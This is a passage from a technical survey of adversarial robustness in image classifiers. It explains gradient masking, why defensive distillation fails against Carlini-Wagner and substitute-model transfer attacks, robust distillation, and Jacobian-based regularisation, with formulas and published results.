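The first-order margin is the smallest such d over the other classes. A gap of 2 and a gradient of length 4 give a margin of 0.5.

When the budget limits the change to each pixel, the distance to the boundary is the size of the score divided by the sum of the gradient's absolute values, instead of by the gradient's length. In the linear classifier from the first section, that sum is 784 × 0.05 = 39.2, so an image with a score of −2 lies 2/39.2 ≈ 0.051 from the boundary, and a change of 0.1 per pixel was more than enough to cross it.

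Multiplying all the logits by 100 raises the gap from 2 to 200 and the gradient's length from 4 to 400, so the margin is still 0.5. The ranking of the classes doesn't change for any input, so every label stays the same. The softmax probabilities do change. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the correct class a probability of 88%, and the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss has a length of 0.12 × 4 ≈ 0.48. With a gap of 200, the wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't store so small a number, so the computer rounds the loss gradient to zero. FGSM perturbs the image using the signs of that gradient, so it leaves the image unchanged.

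Rescaling the target's logits does not affect a substitute-model attacker who sees only labels. The rescaled target returns the same labels, so the attacker trains the same substitute and makes the same adversarial examples, which succeed at the same rate. This is relevant to defensive distillation, which tends to produce networks with very large logits.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed the effect on a real network, a CIFAR-10 classifier that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. Almost every entry of its loss gradient was zero, and PGD with cross-entropy hardly worked. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to restore much of the attack's strength. Croce and Hein also proposed a loss that ignores scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified image it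 is

DLR = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three largest logits. Multiplying them all by 100 changes nothing, because the factor cancels just as it does in the margin.

An attacker with a substitute usually doesn't move straight towards the target's boundary. If the substitute's direction makes an angle φ with the most efficient one, each step closes the gap only cos φ times as fast, so the distance to the boundary becomes

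distance ≈ margin / cos φ

With a margin of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.25, the attacker has to move the input a distance of 2. In the linear example, an attacker whose substitute gets 59% of the gradient signs right would need a perturbation of about 0.28 per pixel, compared with 0.051 for a white-box attacker. These first-order estimates fail when the gradient changes quickly around the image. This can happen after adversarial training with one-step attacks, which may curve the loss sharply close to the training images.

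### Gradient masking

Multiplying the logits by 100 is pure gradient masking, because it makes the target's gradients useless without moving the decision boundary. A missing gradient gives little protection, as the random forests tested by Demontis and colleagues show. A decision tree has no usable gradient, because its output changes in jumps, yet small image changes computed on other models fooled the forests that read digits. One tree checked whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

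Gradient masking led many researchers to believe that their defences worked. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on broken, random, vanishing or exploding gradients, and the paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training.

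They also listed five signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images.
- Random changes within the budget fool the model where gradient attacks do not.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

The second sign is the most useful for substitute attacks. If a black-box attack outperforms the white-box attack, there are adversarial examples within the perturbation budget that the white-box attack failed to find.

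Results from Croce and Hein show the sign. They attacked CIFAR-10 models at a budget of about 0.031 with two versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, one using cross-entropy and the other a variant of DLR. They also ran Square, a score-based black-box attack, and another white-box attack. The table gives the accuracy after each attack, so a lower figure means a more successful attack. Xiao et al. and Mądry et al. trained the other two models.

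| Model | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, DLR | Square (black-box) | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

On the first model, the black-box attack beat cross-entropy PGD by more than 30 points, and the scale-free loss removed this anomaly. The model's designers had reported 43.17%, so they had not relied on cross-entropy PGD. On the second model, the black-box attack beat every white-box attack, which suggests gradient masking that rescaling can't undo. The third model, which was adversarially trained with PGD, behaved as a model with usable gradients should.

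A small difference in favour of the black-box attack is weaker evidence. On nine MNIST models, Square matched or beat every white-box attack, usually by one to three points and never by more than six. The white-box attacks could have fallen short because they stopped at poor local maxima.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) recommends routinely testing a defence with a substitute-model attack, because the attack doesn't need the defended model's gradients. The substitute should be as similar to the target as possible, and an undefended version of the same network, trained on the same data, is a good starting point. The adversarial examples should fool the substitute with high confidence, since those that barely cross its decision boundary may not cross the target's. The paper also recommends comparing attacks image by image, because two attacks with the same average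 success rate can succeed on different images.

A failed substitute attack proves much less than a successful one, because the substitute may align badly with the target. The guidelines warn that some completely ineffective defences would probably pass every item on their checklist.

### The question for each defence

The test for all three defences is whether they enlarge the margin in the directions that a substitute finds. By the distance formula, a defence can do this by increasing the margin itself or by reducing cos φ, so that the target's weakest directions differ from the substitute's. A larger margin in every direction helps against any substitute, whereas a lower cosine helps only until the attacker finds a substitute that aligns better, perhaps by applying the same defence to it.

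To test whether a defence hinders transfer, researchers can train the same network with and without it and attack both versions with the same substitutes. For each image that both versions classify correctly, they increase the change along the substitute's direction until each version makes a mistake, then compare the two distances. If the distances are the same, the defence has not hindered that attack, however small it has made the target's gradients. If the defended version needs a larger change, the next step is to repeat the comparison with substitutes that align better with the target and with white-box attacks that use a scale-free loss.

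## Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to shrink neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton and two co-authors trained a small network on the output probabilities of a large one, so that a device such as a phone could run a model that was nearly as accurate. Papernot and colleagues used the same procedure as a defence, but made the second network as large as the first.

### The procedure

Defensive distillation has four steps:

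1. Train a network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a temperature T above 1.
2. Run every training image through the teacher, still at temperature T, and record the probabilities. These are the soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same architecture, the student, on the same images and the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and deploy the student.

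In the softmax, T divides every logit z_i, so a high temperature gives softer probabilities. In step 3 the student minimises the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities F and its own, F′:

−Σ_i F_i(x) · log F′_i(x)

With an ordinary label, only the correct class's term in this sum remains, while with a soft label all the terms count. If the teacher gives a badly written 7 a probability of 0.6 of being a 7 and 0.4 of being a 1, the student learns to give the 1 a substantial probability too, whereas an ordinary label would push the student towards complete confidence in the 7.

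The defender never has to generate an adversarial example, and the deployed network costs no more to run than before.

### Why it was supposed to make the model smoother

The main argument of Papernot and colleagues concerns the Jacobian. Differentiating the softmax with the quotient rule gives, for the probability of class i and input value j,

∂F_i/∂x_j = (1/T) · F_i · Σ_l F_l · (∂z_i/∂x_j − ∂z_l/∂x_j)

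Every entry of the Jacobian carries a factor of 1/T, where T is the temperature, and the logits inside the exponentials are also divided by T. Papernot et al. concluded that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature reduces every entry.

That is not quite true even for fixed logits, because the temperature also changes the probabilities F. With two classes, the formula reduces to p(1 − p)/T times the gradient of the logit gap, where p is the winning class's probability. For a gap of 5, p(1 − p)/T rises from 0.0066 at T = 1 to 0.0235 at T = 10, making the model more than three times as sensitive. The 1/T factor outweighs this effect only at much higher temperatures, such as T = 100, where p(1 − p)/T is 0.0025.

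Step 4 is a bigger problem, because the deployed student runs at T = 1 and the factor of 1/T disappears. Papernot and colleagues saw this, but suspected that training had already stored the low sensitivity in the weights, and that lowering the temperature would only make the probabilities more extreme without changing their order. They left a formal analysis to future work.

They also offered an argument from learning theory. A training method generalises well if it fits its training data and swapping one training example barely changes the result. They expected distillation to have this stability because soft labels from two nearly identical training sets should be nearly identical. They admitted they had not proved that a distilled network generalises better than an ordinary one. Even a proof would have covered only new inputs drawn from the same source as the training data, whereas an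 attacker picks inputs because the model gets them wrong.

They also showed that the student's loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the teacher's, so perfect training would turn the student into a copy of the teacher, which is an ordinary network with no defence. This is a reason for doubt, because any gain in margin would have to come from the ways in which the student fails to copy the teacher. They observed that the student resisted attacks better in practice, and attributed this to training being approximate.

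### The 2015 results

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). This attack uses the Jacobian to rank input values by how much changing them would move the image towards a chosen wrong class. It then changes the top-ranked values by a large amount and repeats until the network outputs that class. The researchers allowed it to change at most 112 values, about 14% of an MNIST digit. For each network, they picked 100 test images and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes, for a total of 900 attempts.

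| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The defence reduced clean accuracy very little. The change was at most 1.37 percentage points at any temperature, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 sometimes rose slightly.

At T = 1, where the student learned from soft labels at the ordinary temperature, the attack succeeded about as often as it did against an undefended network. Soft labels by themselves therefore gave almost no protection, and the protection grew with the temperature. Similarly, in another experiment in the same paper, the attack still succeeded 86% of the time when the researchers softened the MNIST labels by hand, giving the correct class a target of 0.9.

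They also measured gradients on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 images without distillation and for 7,908 at T = 100. They described this as a reduction by a factor of 10³⁰ and took it as a sign of a smoother model. However, no plausible amount of smoothing shrinks gradients that much, and they were computing in 32-bit arithmetic, where 10⁻⁴⁰ is close to the smallest positive number the computer can store.

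In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel added an FGSM test on MNIST in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. At ε = 0.3, the attack succeeded 88.03% of the time on the undefended network and less than 1.5% of the time on one distilled at T = 100. As in 2015, they ran the attack directly on the defended network.

### What the temperature really did

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found the explanation in the size of the logits. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

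A network with logits z at temperature T gives the same probabilities as one with logits z/T at temperature 1. Training at T = 100 therefore favours the same function as ordinary training, except that the logits grow to 100 times their usual size. Step 4 removes the division by T and leaves the large logits in place.

Suppose that an ordinary network gives the correct class a logit 5 higher than its only rival. The rival's probability is

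e⁻⁵ / (1 + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.0067

After distillation at T = 100 the gap is 500, and the rival's probability is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds this probability to zero, which makes the input gradient zero too. A gap of about 103 is enough to cause this.

The distilled network is therefore not smoother in any useful sense. Away from the decision boundary, its probabilities are flat because they are all 0 or 1. At the boundary, where the two classes are equally likely, the probability changes a hundred times as fast as in the ordinary network. A gradient attack on a correctly classified image starts in the flat region, where it has no gradient to follow.

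In 2015, Papernot and colleagues reported that the average confidence of their CIFAR-10 network rose from 71.85% at a distillation temperature of T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20, counting every wrong answer as zero. The network's accuracy at T = 20 was 81.39%, so its confidence in its correct answers averaged about 99.6%. They wrote that higher confidence should lead to "strictly better models".

Large logits also hinder attacks that avoid the softmax. Carlini and Wagner found that a version of JSMA that works on the logits also failed on distilled networks. That attack gives all logit changes equal weight. If brightening a pixel raises the target class's logit by 10 but a very unlikely class's logit by 15, the attack rejects the pixel, even though the unlikely class would still have a probability of practically zero. Larger logits make such errors more common.

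### A direct attack on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner then built an attack that does not depend on the size of the logits. For a chosen wrong class t, it looks for the smallest change to the image that brings the following quantity down to its minimum:

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

The first term inside the outer brackets is the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of class t, and it is negative once the network classifies the input as t. The constant κ sets how far ahead class t must be before the attack stops trying to increase its lead. With κ = 0, any lead is enough. Because f uses a difference of logits, its gradient doesn't vanish when the logits are large.

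The attack found an adversarial example for every image on networks distilled at T = 100, whichever of three measures of change it minimised. The table shows the average change it needed when the wrong class it aimed for was chosen at random.

| What the attack minimised | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
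| Total length of the change | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to any pixel | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. This is fair for the digits, but on CIFAR-10 two of the three distances rose by about 80%. Still, the L∞ distance of 0.023 is below the common budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), so an attacker with that budget would succeed on a typical image.

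Carlini and Wagner also tested the central claim of the 2015 paper, that a higher temperature gives more protection, by attacking MNIST networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell steeply as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. With Carlini and Wagner's own attack, the correlation between the temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05. Raising the temperature had made JSMA fail more often without moving the decision boundary further away.

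Vanishing gradients don't fully explain why FGSM fails on distilled networks. Dividing a distilled network's logits by T before the softmax should undo the vanishing, and Carlini and Wagner say this makes the older optimisation attack of Szegedy and colleagues work again. FGSM still fails after the division, and they could not explain why. Something about the distilled network's gradient other than its size seems to make a single step in its direction unhelpful.

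### Attacking a distilled target from outside

None of this requires the attacker to see the target's logits. Carlini and Wagner reasoned that a defence must stop adversarial examples from transferring, since an attacker can otherwise make them on an undefended network and send them to the defended one. They tested this with high values of κ, which produce images that the undefended network misclassifies with high confidence.

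As a baseline, Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred from the first to the second rose steadily with κ, the margin by which the first network must misclassify an example, and reached nearly 100% at about κ = 20. When they replaced the second network with one distilled at T = 100, the transfer rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. Distillation therefore made transfer harder, since doubling the margin requires a larger change to the image. This agrees with the direct attack, which also needed slightly larger changes on distilled digit networks.

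Papernot and colleagues, who introduced the substitute attack, reached a similar conclusion. They could not distil the models on the commercial services, so they trained their own MNIST targets at T = 5, 10 and 100. They ran FGSM directly on each target and on a substitute trained on the target's labels. The direct attack failed, but the attack through the substitute succeeded at every temperature.

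The scaling argument explains most of this result. Distillation makes the logits larger, but this doesn't change the labels the attacker uses to train the substitute. Distillation also hardly moves the decision boundary that the substitute's adversarial images have to cross. In Carlini and Wagner's test on digits, the average distance to the boundary was 0.18 per pixel with distillation and 0.16 without it.

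In a later experiment, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017, *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*) varied the target's temperature separately from that of the attacker's model. They trained networks at eleven temperatures from 5 to 100, made adversarial examples on some of them and tested these on all the others. Their attack adds random noise to the image at each step, which helps it escape the flat regions, and it succeeds only if the target outputs one particular wrong class.

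| Attacker's model | Target at T = 5 | Target at T = 20 | Target at T = 50 | Target at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled at T = 5 | 86.6% | 84.4% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| Distilled at T = 20 | 46.6% | 55.5% | 44.4% | 46.6% |
| Distilled at T = 100 | 26.6% | 24.4% | 26.6% | 26.6% |

The success rate depends heavily on the temperature of the attacker's own model and little on the target's. Adversarial examples made on the model distilled at T = 5 fool the T = 100 target three times as often as examples made directly on that target. As the scaling argument predicts, high temperatures make adversarial examples harder to create but do little to stop examples that already exist.

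Liu and colleagues considered the case of a company that releases a model distilled at a low temperature and later replaces it with one distilled at a higher temperature. Attackers who kept adversarial examples made on the old model could use them on the new one. They conceded that an attacker without such a low-temperature model could not use this method. The 2016 substitute test suggests that this limitation matters less than it seems, because the attacker can train an undistilled substitute instead.

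### The 2017 revision

In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel acknowledged that attackers could evade the defence by transferring examples from an undefended model or by using optimisation attacks like Carlini and Wagner's. They attributed the second weakness to gradient masking, and proposed a variant that trains both networks at T = 1 instead of at a high temperature.

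The second network learns from the first how uncertain the first one is. To measure this uncertainty, the defender uses dropout, which switches off neurons at random. Dropout is normally used only during training, but here the defender leaves it on afterwards and runs each training image through the first network several times. Each run gives slightly different logits, and their spread around the average, σ(x), is large when the network is unsure about the image.

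The second network has one extra class, for outliers. Its label for a training image splits the probability between that class and the correct one:

- correct class: 1 − α · σ(x) / σ_max
- outlier class: α · σ(x) / σ_max
- every other class: 0

Here σ_max is the largest spread over the training set and α sets the weight given to the uncertainty. The second network learns to label images as outliers if the first network was uncertain about them. The hope was that it would also label adversarial examples as outliers, since they lie away from the ordinary data. If α is 1 or more, the network starts to reject ordinary images as well.

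Papernot and McDaniel also added a loss term meant to help against very small changes. In the printed formula, the term is constant for any correctly classified image, so it would have no effect on training for those images. A sign error seems the most likely explanation.

They tested the variant on MNIST with twenty dropout runs and α = 0.9. Clean accuracy fell from 98.41% to 97.28%, and the network rejected fewer than 1% of ordinary digits. Without the defence, a variant of FGSM fooled the network 90.8% of the time, JSMA 92.2% and an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's 96.0%. With the defence, the network correctly classified or rejected a large share of the examples from the first two attacks, as long as the total length of the change was below 4, which is fairly large and equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.14. Above a length of 5, the changes began to alter the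 digit itself. The optimisation attack could still succeed at some sizes of change.

The test with transferred examples was deliberately hard. The attacker's models had the target's architecture and training data, and some were undefended while others were trained with the same defence. The target misclassified about as many transferred examples as white-box ones and rejected slightly more of them as outliers, which is a much better result than the original defence achieved. If the defence had been hiding gradients, the transferred examples should have fooled the target clearly more often than the white-box ones.

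The evidence is still thin, and Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary. They tested one small network on one dataset of digits, which are much easier to defend than photographs. The variant also uses no temperature and no information about which classes resemble each other, and part of its success comes from rejecting inputs instead of classifying them. It shares with the 2015 method mainly the idea of training a second network on something the first one computed, so its results can't show that the original works.

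### Why the original figures are still in circulation

Papers have continued to report success with defensive distillation since 2016, and the attacks they used explain much of that success. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation*, applied distillation at temperatures as high as 5,000 to a network that outlines tumours in brain scans. Under their strongest attack, distillation at T = 5,000 improved the overlap between the predicted and true outlines by 0.14 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also did better than adversarial training.

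They concentrated on one-step attacks such as FGSM, computed on the defended network itself, and left transferred examples to future work. Vanishing gradients are most easily mistaken for robustness under these conditions. The benefits also kept growing up to a temperature of 5,000, which is easier to explain by ever larger logits than by better labels. Sen, Sen and Chatterjee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models*, likewise proposed a modified form of distillation as a defence against FGSM.

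Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, used photographs of skin lesions and reported that defensive distillation reduced attack success by 38%, compared with 58% for adversarial training. They found distillation less effective against PGD than against weaker attacks, and warned that it was insufficient against strong white-box attacks. Nearly all their simulated attacks were white-box.

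The 38% is hard to interpret because Gerhart and Iyangar give neither a perturbation budget nor the success rates before and after the defence. The attack they describe in most detail, Nightshade, corrupts training data and does not use adversarial examples at test time. They also report that distillation made the network 15% slower to run. The standard method changes neither the network's size nor its final temperature, so they may have implemented something else.

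Reviews still repeat the 2015 numbers without new tests. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) calls the fall in attack success from 95% to under 0.5% a remarkable improvement and attributes it to the 10³⁰ reduction in gradients, which is a symptom of the defence's weakness. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, a recent review, recommends the technique as a powerful tool for uses such as autonomous driving and medical diagnosis. Another review, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), takes account of Carlini's work and concludes that distillation needs to be combined with adversarial training or with methods for detecting adversarial examples.

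The recent study closest to the 2016 substitute test is *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025). It examines an open standard that lets outside companies supply the machine-learning apps that manage mobile phone radio networks. The attacker controls or compromises one app and can read and alter the data that another app uses. By observing the second app's inputs and decisions, the attacker collects enough labelled examples to train a substitute without querying that app.

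Some of these apps must decide within 10 milliseconds to a second, which leaves little time to compute a new change for each input. Gajjar and colleagues therefore also used the substitute to find one fixed change that causes errors on most inputs. They tested the attack on an app that detects radio interference, using a real test network, and on one that switches off equipment to save power, using an emulator. They report that the attack remained effective against defensive distillation. The data were radio measurements instead of handwritten digits, so the weakness isn't limited to images.

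### Distillation from a robust teacher

Many recent papers have "distillation" in their titles and do report real robustness. Most of them use a different method, often called robust distillation, in which the teacher has already gone through adversarial training. In a common version, the student sees an adversarial example x′ made against itself, and learns to give it the probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered image x. If KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, the student minimises

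KL( F_teacher(x) ‖ F_student(x′) )

Adversarial robustness distillation is usually meant to transfer the robustness of a large network to a smaller one, or to give adversarial training better labels. *DARD* (2025), short for Dice Adversarial Robustness Distillation, is one example, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses several teachers at once. *LTD* (2021), or Low Temperature Distillation, combines soft labels with adversarial training and keeps the temperature low, with the stated aim of avoiding gradient masking.

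The difference arises because a perfectly trained student is a copy of its teacher. If the teacher is an ordinary network, the student has the same ordinary decision boundary, and the high temperature only adds large logits. If adversarial training has already moved the teacher's boundary away from the data, the student copies that better boundary, so its robustness comes from the adversarial examples rather than from distillation.

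Robust distillation should therefore resist substitute-model attacks about as well as the adversarial training it relies on, and the evidence on adversarial training is the right basis for an estimate. It may also share the risk of building on a public network, because a public teacher is probably a well-aligned substitute for a student that closely imitates it.

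## Jacobian-based regularisation

Defensive distillation made the input gradient vanish but barely moved the decision boundary. Jacobian-based regularisation also aims for small gradients, so it may have the same weakness. It adds to the training loss a penalty that grows when the outputs respond strongly to the input. Training can lower this penalty by moving the boundary away from the training images, which helps against any attacker, or by rescaling the logits, which doesn't. Which of these happens depends on what the penalty measures.

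### The deep contractive network

In 2014 Gu and Rigazio came to this idea after a simpler defence had failed. They had trained a second network, an autoencoder, to turn adversarial images back into clean ones before they reached the classifier. It repaired at least 90% of them, even those made on a different network from the one used to make its training examples. But an attacker can treat the autoencoder and the classifier as one long network, and fooling that network took only 40% to 60% as much change to the image as fooling the classifier alone. Gu and Rigazio concluded that the classifier itself had to be trained to be insensitive to small changes in its input.

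Ideally, they wrote, the loss for each training image would include the size of the whole Jacobian:

L(t, y) + λ · ‖∂y/∂x‖

Here t is the correct label, y the network's output, and ‖∂y/∂x‖ the square root of the sum of all the squared entries in the Jacobian. The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts. Gu and Rigazio considered this too expensive to compute during training, so they penalised each layer separately. If h₀ is the input and h_j the output of layer j, the deep contractive network minimises

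L(t, y) + Σ_j λ_j · ‖∂h_j/∂h_{j−1}‖

By the chain rule, the full Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians. Keeping each layer's Jacobian small therefore keeps the full Jacobian small, but isn't necessary. If a network stretches some direction by 10 in one layer and shrinks it by 10 in the next, its overall derivative in that direction is 1, but the layer-wise penalty still applies to the stretch by 10. The penalty therefore rules out some stable networks, and Gu and Rigazio accepted that it limits what a network can learn.

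They tested it on four kinds of MNIST network. Distortion in the table is the root-mean-square change per pixel that an attack needed. (The printed formula lacks the square root, but the figures are plausible only with it.)

| Network | Clean error, without → with penalty | Distortion, without → with penalty | Increase in distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.8% → 2.3% | 0.084 → 0.107 | 27% |
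| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.6% → 2.0% | 0.087 → 0.102 | 17% |
| Built on an autoencoder | 2.0% → 2.0% | 0.098 → 0.106 | 8% |
| Convolutional | 0.9% → 1.2% | 0.095 → 0.106 | 12% |

The attack fooled the penalised networks on every image, but it had no limit on the size of its changes. Gu and Rigazio set its strength so that about 99% or more of attempts would succeed, then measured how large the changes were. The defence should therefore be judged by the increase in distortion, which was a modest 8% to 27%. Even that increase is uncertain, because Gu and Rigazio used one strength setting for a whole dataset instead of searching for the smallest change to each image, which loosely overestimates the distortion needed. A distortion of 0.084 corresponds to a total length of about 2.4, whereas Carlini and Wagner later needed an average of 1.76 on an ordinary MNIST network of their own.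 The increase is therefore weak evidence that the margin grew.

Adding random noise to the training images is simpler and gave much of the same gain. If the noise has standard deviation σ at every pixel, the squared change in the outputs averages about σ² times the sum of the squared Jacobian entries, so this penalises the Jacobian indirectly. On the network with 200 units per layer, noise alone raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.095, or to 0.099 when the hidden layers also received noise. The penalty alone raised it to 0.102, and the two together raised it to 0.108.

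Gu and Rigazio attacked each penalised network directly and did not test it on adversarial examples made on another classifier. According to Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida's *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019), several groups later reported that the layer-wise penalty lowered clean accuracy, and Carlini and Wagner reported that it barely improved robustness.

### Penalties on the whole network

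Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun had already published a penalty on the whole network in 1992, to help networks generalise to new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested it as a defence. It charges the network for the squared length of the input gradient:

L + λ · ‖∇ₓ L‖²

Drucker and LeCun called the method double backpropagation, after the computation it requires. One backward pass finds the input gradient. A second finds how the length of that gradient would change with each weight, which requires second derivatives. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that each batch took slightly more than twice as long as in ordinary training, compared with about three times as long for their version of adversarial training.

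The input gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of the logits' Jacobian:

∇ₓ L = Σ_c (p_c − y_c) · ∇ₓ z_c

Here p_c is the model's probability for class c, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the model is right and confident, every weight is close to zero, so the input gradient is tiny even if the logits change steeply with the input. Training could therefore reduce the penalty just by scaling up the logits, as distillation does, without moving the decision boundary.

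Misclassified training images work against this shortcut of inflating the logits, because their input gradients grow with the logits, so an experiment is needed to see which effect is larger. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that their regularised networks assigned small but clearly nonzero probabilities to the classes they did not predict, whereas in distilled networks those probabilities vanished, so their penalty evidently did not work by inflating the logits.

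Hoffman and colleagues penalised the logits' Jacobian itself, with the training loss

L + (λ/2) · ‖J‖², where ‖J‖² = Σ_{c,i} (∂z_c/∂x_i)²

Larger logits now raise the penalty. Computing ‖J‖² exactly takes one backward pass per class, which is ten for MNIST and a thousand for ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues estimated it from a single pass with a random projection. They draw a random vector v of length 1, with one entry per class, and use the fact that

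‖J‖² = C · E[ ‖∇ₓ(v · z)‖² ]

where C is the number of classes and E the average over random choices of v. The squared entries of v add up to 1, so each averages 1/C, and the products of different entries average zero. The squared gradient of v · z therefore averages a C-th of the sum of the squared rows, and multiplying by C restores the total. One random vector per image is a noisy estimate, but the noise largely cancels over a batch of 100, and the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from those trained with the exact penalty. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST and at most about twice as long on CIFAR-10.

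On MNIST the penalty cut the size of the Jacobian from 32.9 to 1.1 and left clean accuracy at about 99%. On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional network, the size fell from 115.1 to 4.0 and clean accuracy from 76.8% to 75.4%. Hoffman and colleagues took the smaller MNIST Jacobian as a sign of larger margins, but a smaller Jacobian alone doesn't quite show that, because dividing all the logits by 30 would shrink it just as much and leave every boundary in place. The argument also depends on the cross-entropy term. Cross-entropy is lower when the gap between the logits is wide, and the penalty is lower when the slope is gentle, so the easiest way to keep both low is to move the boundary further from the inputs.

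Their attacks are better evidence. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack, which works on differences of logits, and found that a stronger penalty could typically double the distance to an adversarial example without much loss of clean accuracy. They also reported that the penalty beat adversarial training on MNIST, but the comparison favoured the penalty. Their adversarially trained network had seen FGSM examples with ε of at most 0.01, while the PGD attack in the test could change each pixel by up to 32/255, about twelve times as much.

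These tests were all white-box, except for a set of plots of the regions that MNIST networks assign to each class. In these plots, FGSM examples made on an undefended network did not fool the defended one. However, the plots show only a few digits, and the defended network had also gone through adversarial training.

### The link to adversarial training

A penalty on the input gradient and training on adversarial examples look like different ideas, but for small changes they are nearly the same. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss that an attacker can cause within the budget. For a small change δ, the loss is roughly

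L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ_i δ_i · ∂L/∂x_i

If each δ_i can be at most ε in size, the sum is largest when every δ_i equals ε times the sign of its derivative, which is exactly FGSM's change. Each term is then ε times the absolute value of a derivative, so

max L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε · ‖∇ₓ L(x)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. Training on the worst case is therefore about the same as ordinary training plus a penalty of ε times this sum. If the budget limits the total length of the change instead, the same argument gives the ordinary length of the gradient.

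*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) tested this correspondence by training networks with gradient penalties and with matching kinds of adversarial examples. All the methods, including training with PGD, gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The paper concluded that adversarial vulnerability is largely a first-order effect, meaning that gradients at the original image explain most of it.

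The approximation can still fail badly on a single image, even for a linear classifier. In the example from the first section, 784 weights of size 0.05 gave an image of a 3 a score of −2. Its loss is 0.13, and the absolute values of its input gradient add up to 4.67. At ε = 0.1, the formula predicts a worst-case loss of 0.59, but the attack raises the score to 1.92 and the loss to 2.06. The penalty depends on the modest slope at the original image, while adversarial training uses the loss at the perturbed image, which is across the decision boundary.

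### Slopes at a point and changes of finite size

The main objection to Jacobian penalties is that they constrain the derivative only at the training points, while an attacker takes a step of finite size. A network could be flat at every training image and steep a hundredth of a pixel unit away. Papernot and colleagues had already raised this objection in the distillation paper.

One reply is to penalise how fast the slope changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed a penalty on the curvature of the loss in 2018, and Qin and colleagues trained networks to be nearly linear around each image in 2019. Rocamora and colleagues later measured departures from linearity with a quantity that is easy to state. Pick two random points x + η₁ and x + η₂ within the budget and a number α between 0 and 1, and compute

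| α·L(x + η₁) + (1 − α)·L(x + η₂) − L(x + αη₁ + (1 − α)η₂) |²

This error is zero if the loss is linear between the two points. If a network's gradient at x and this error around x are both small, the loss can't have a steep slope nearby, at least in most directions.

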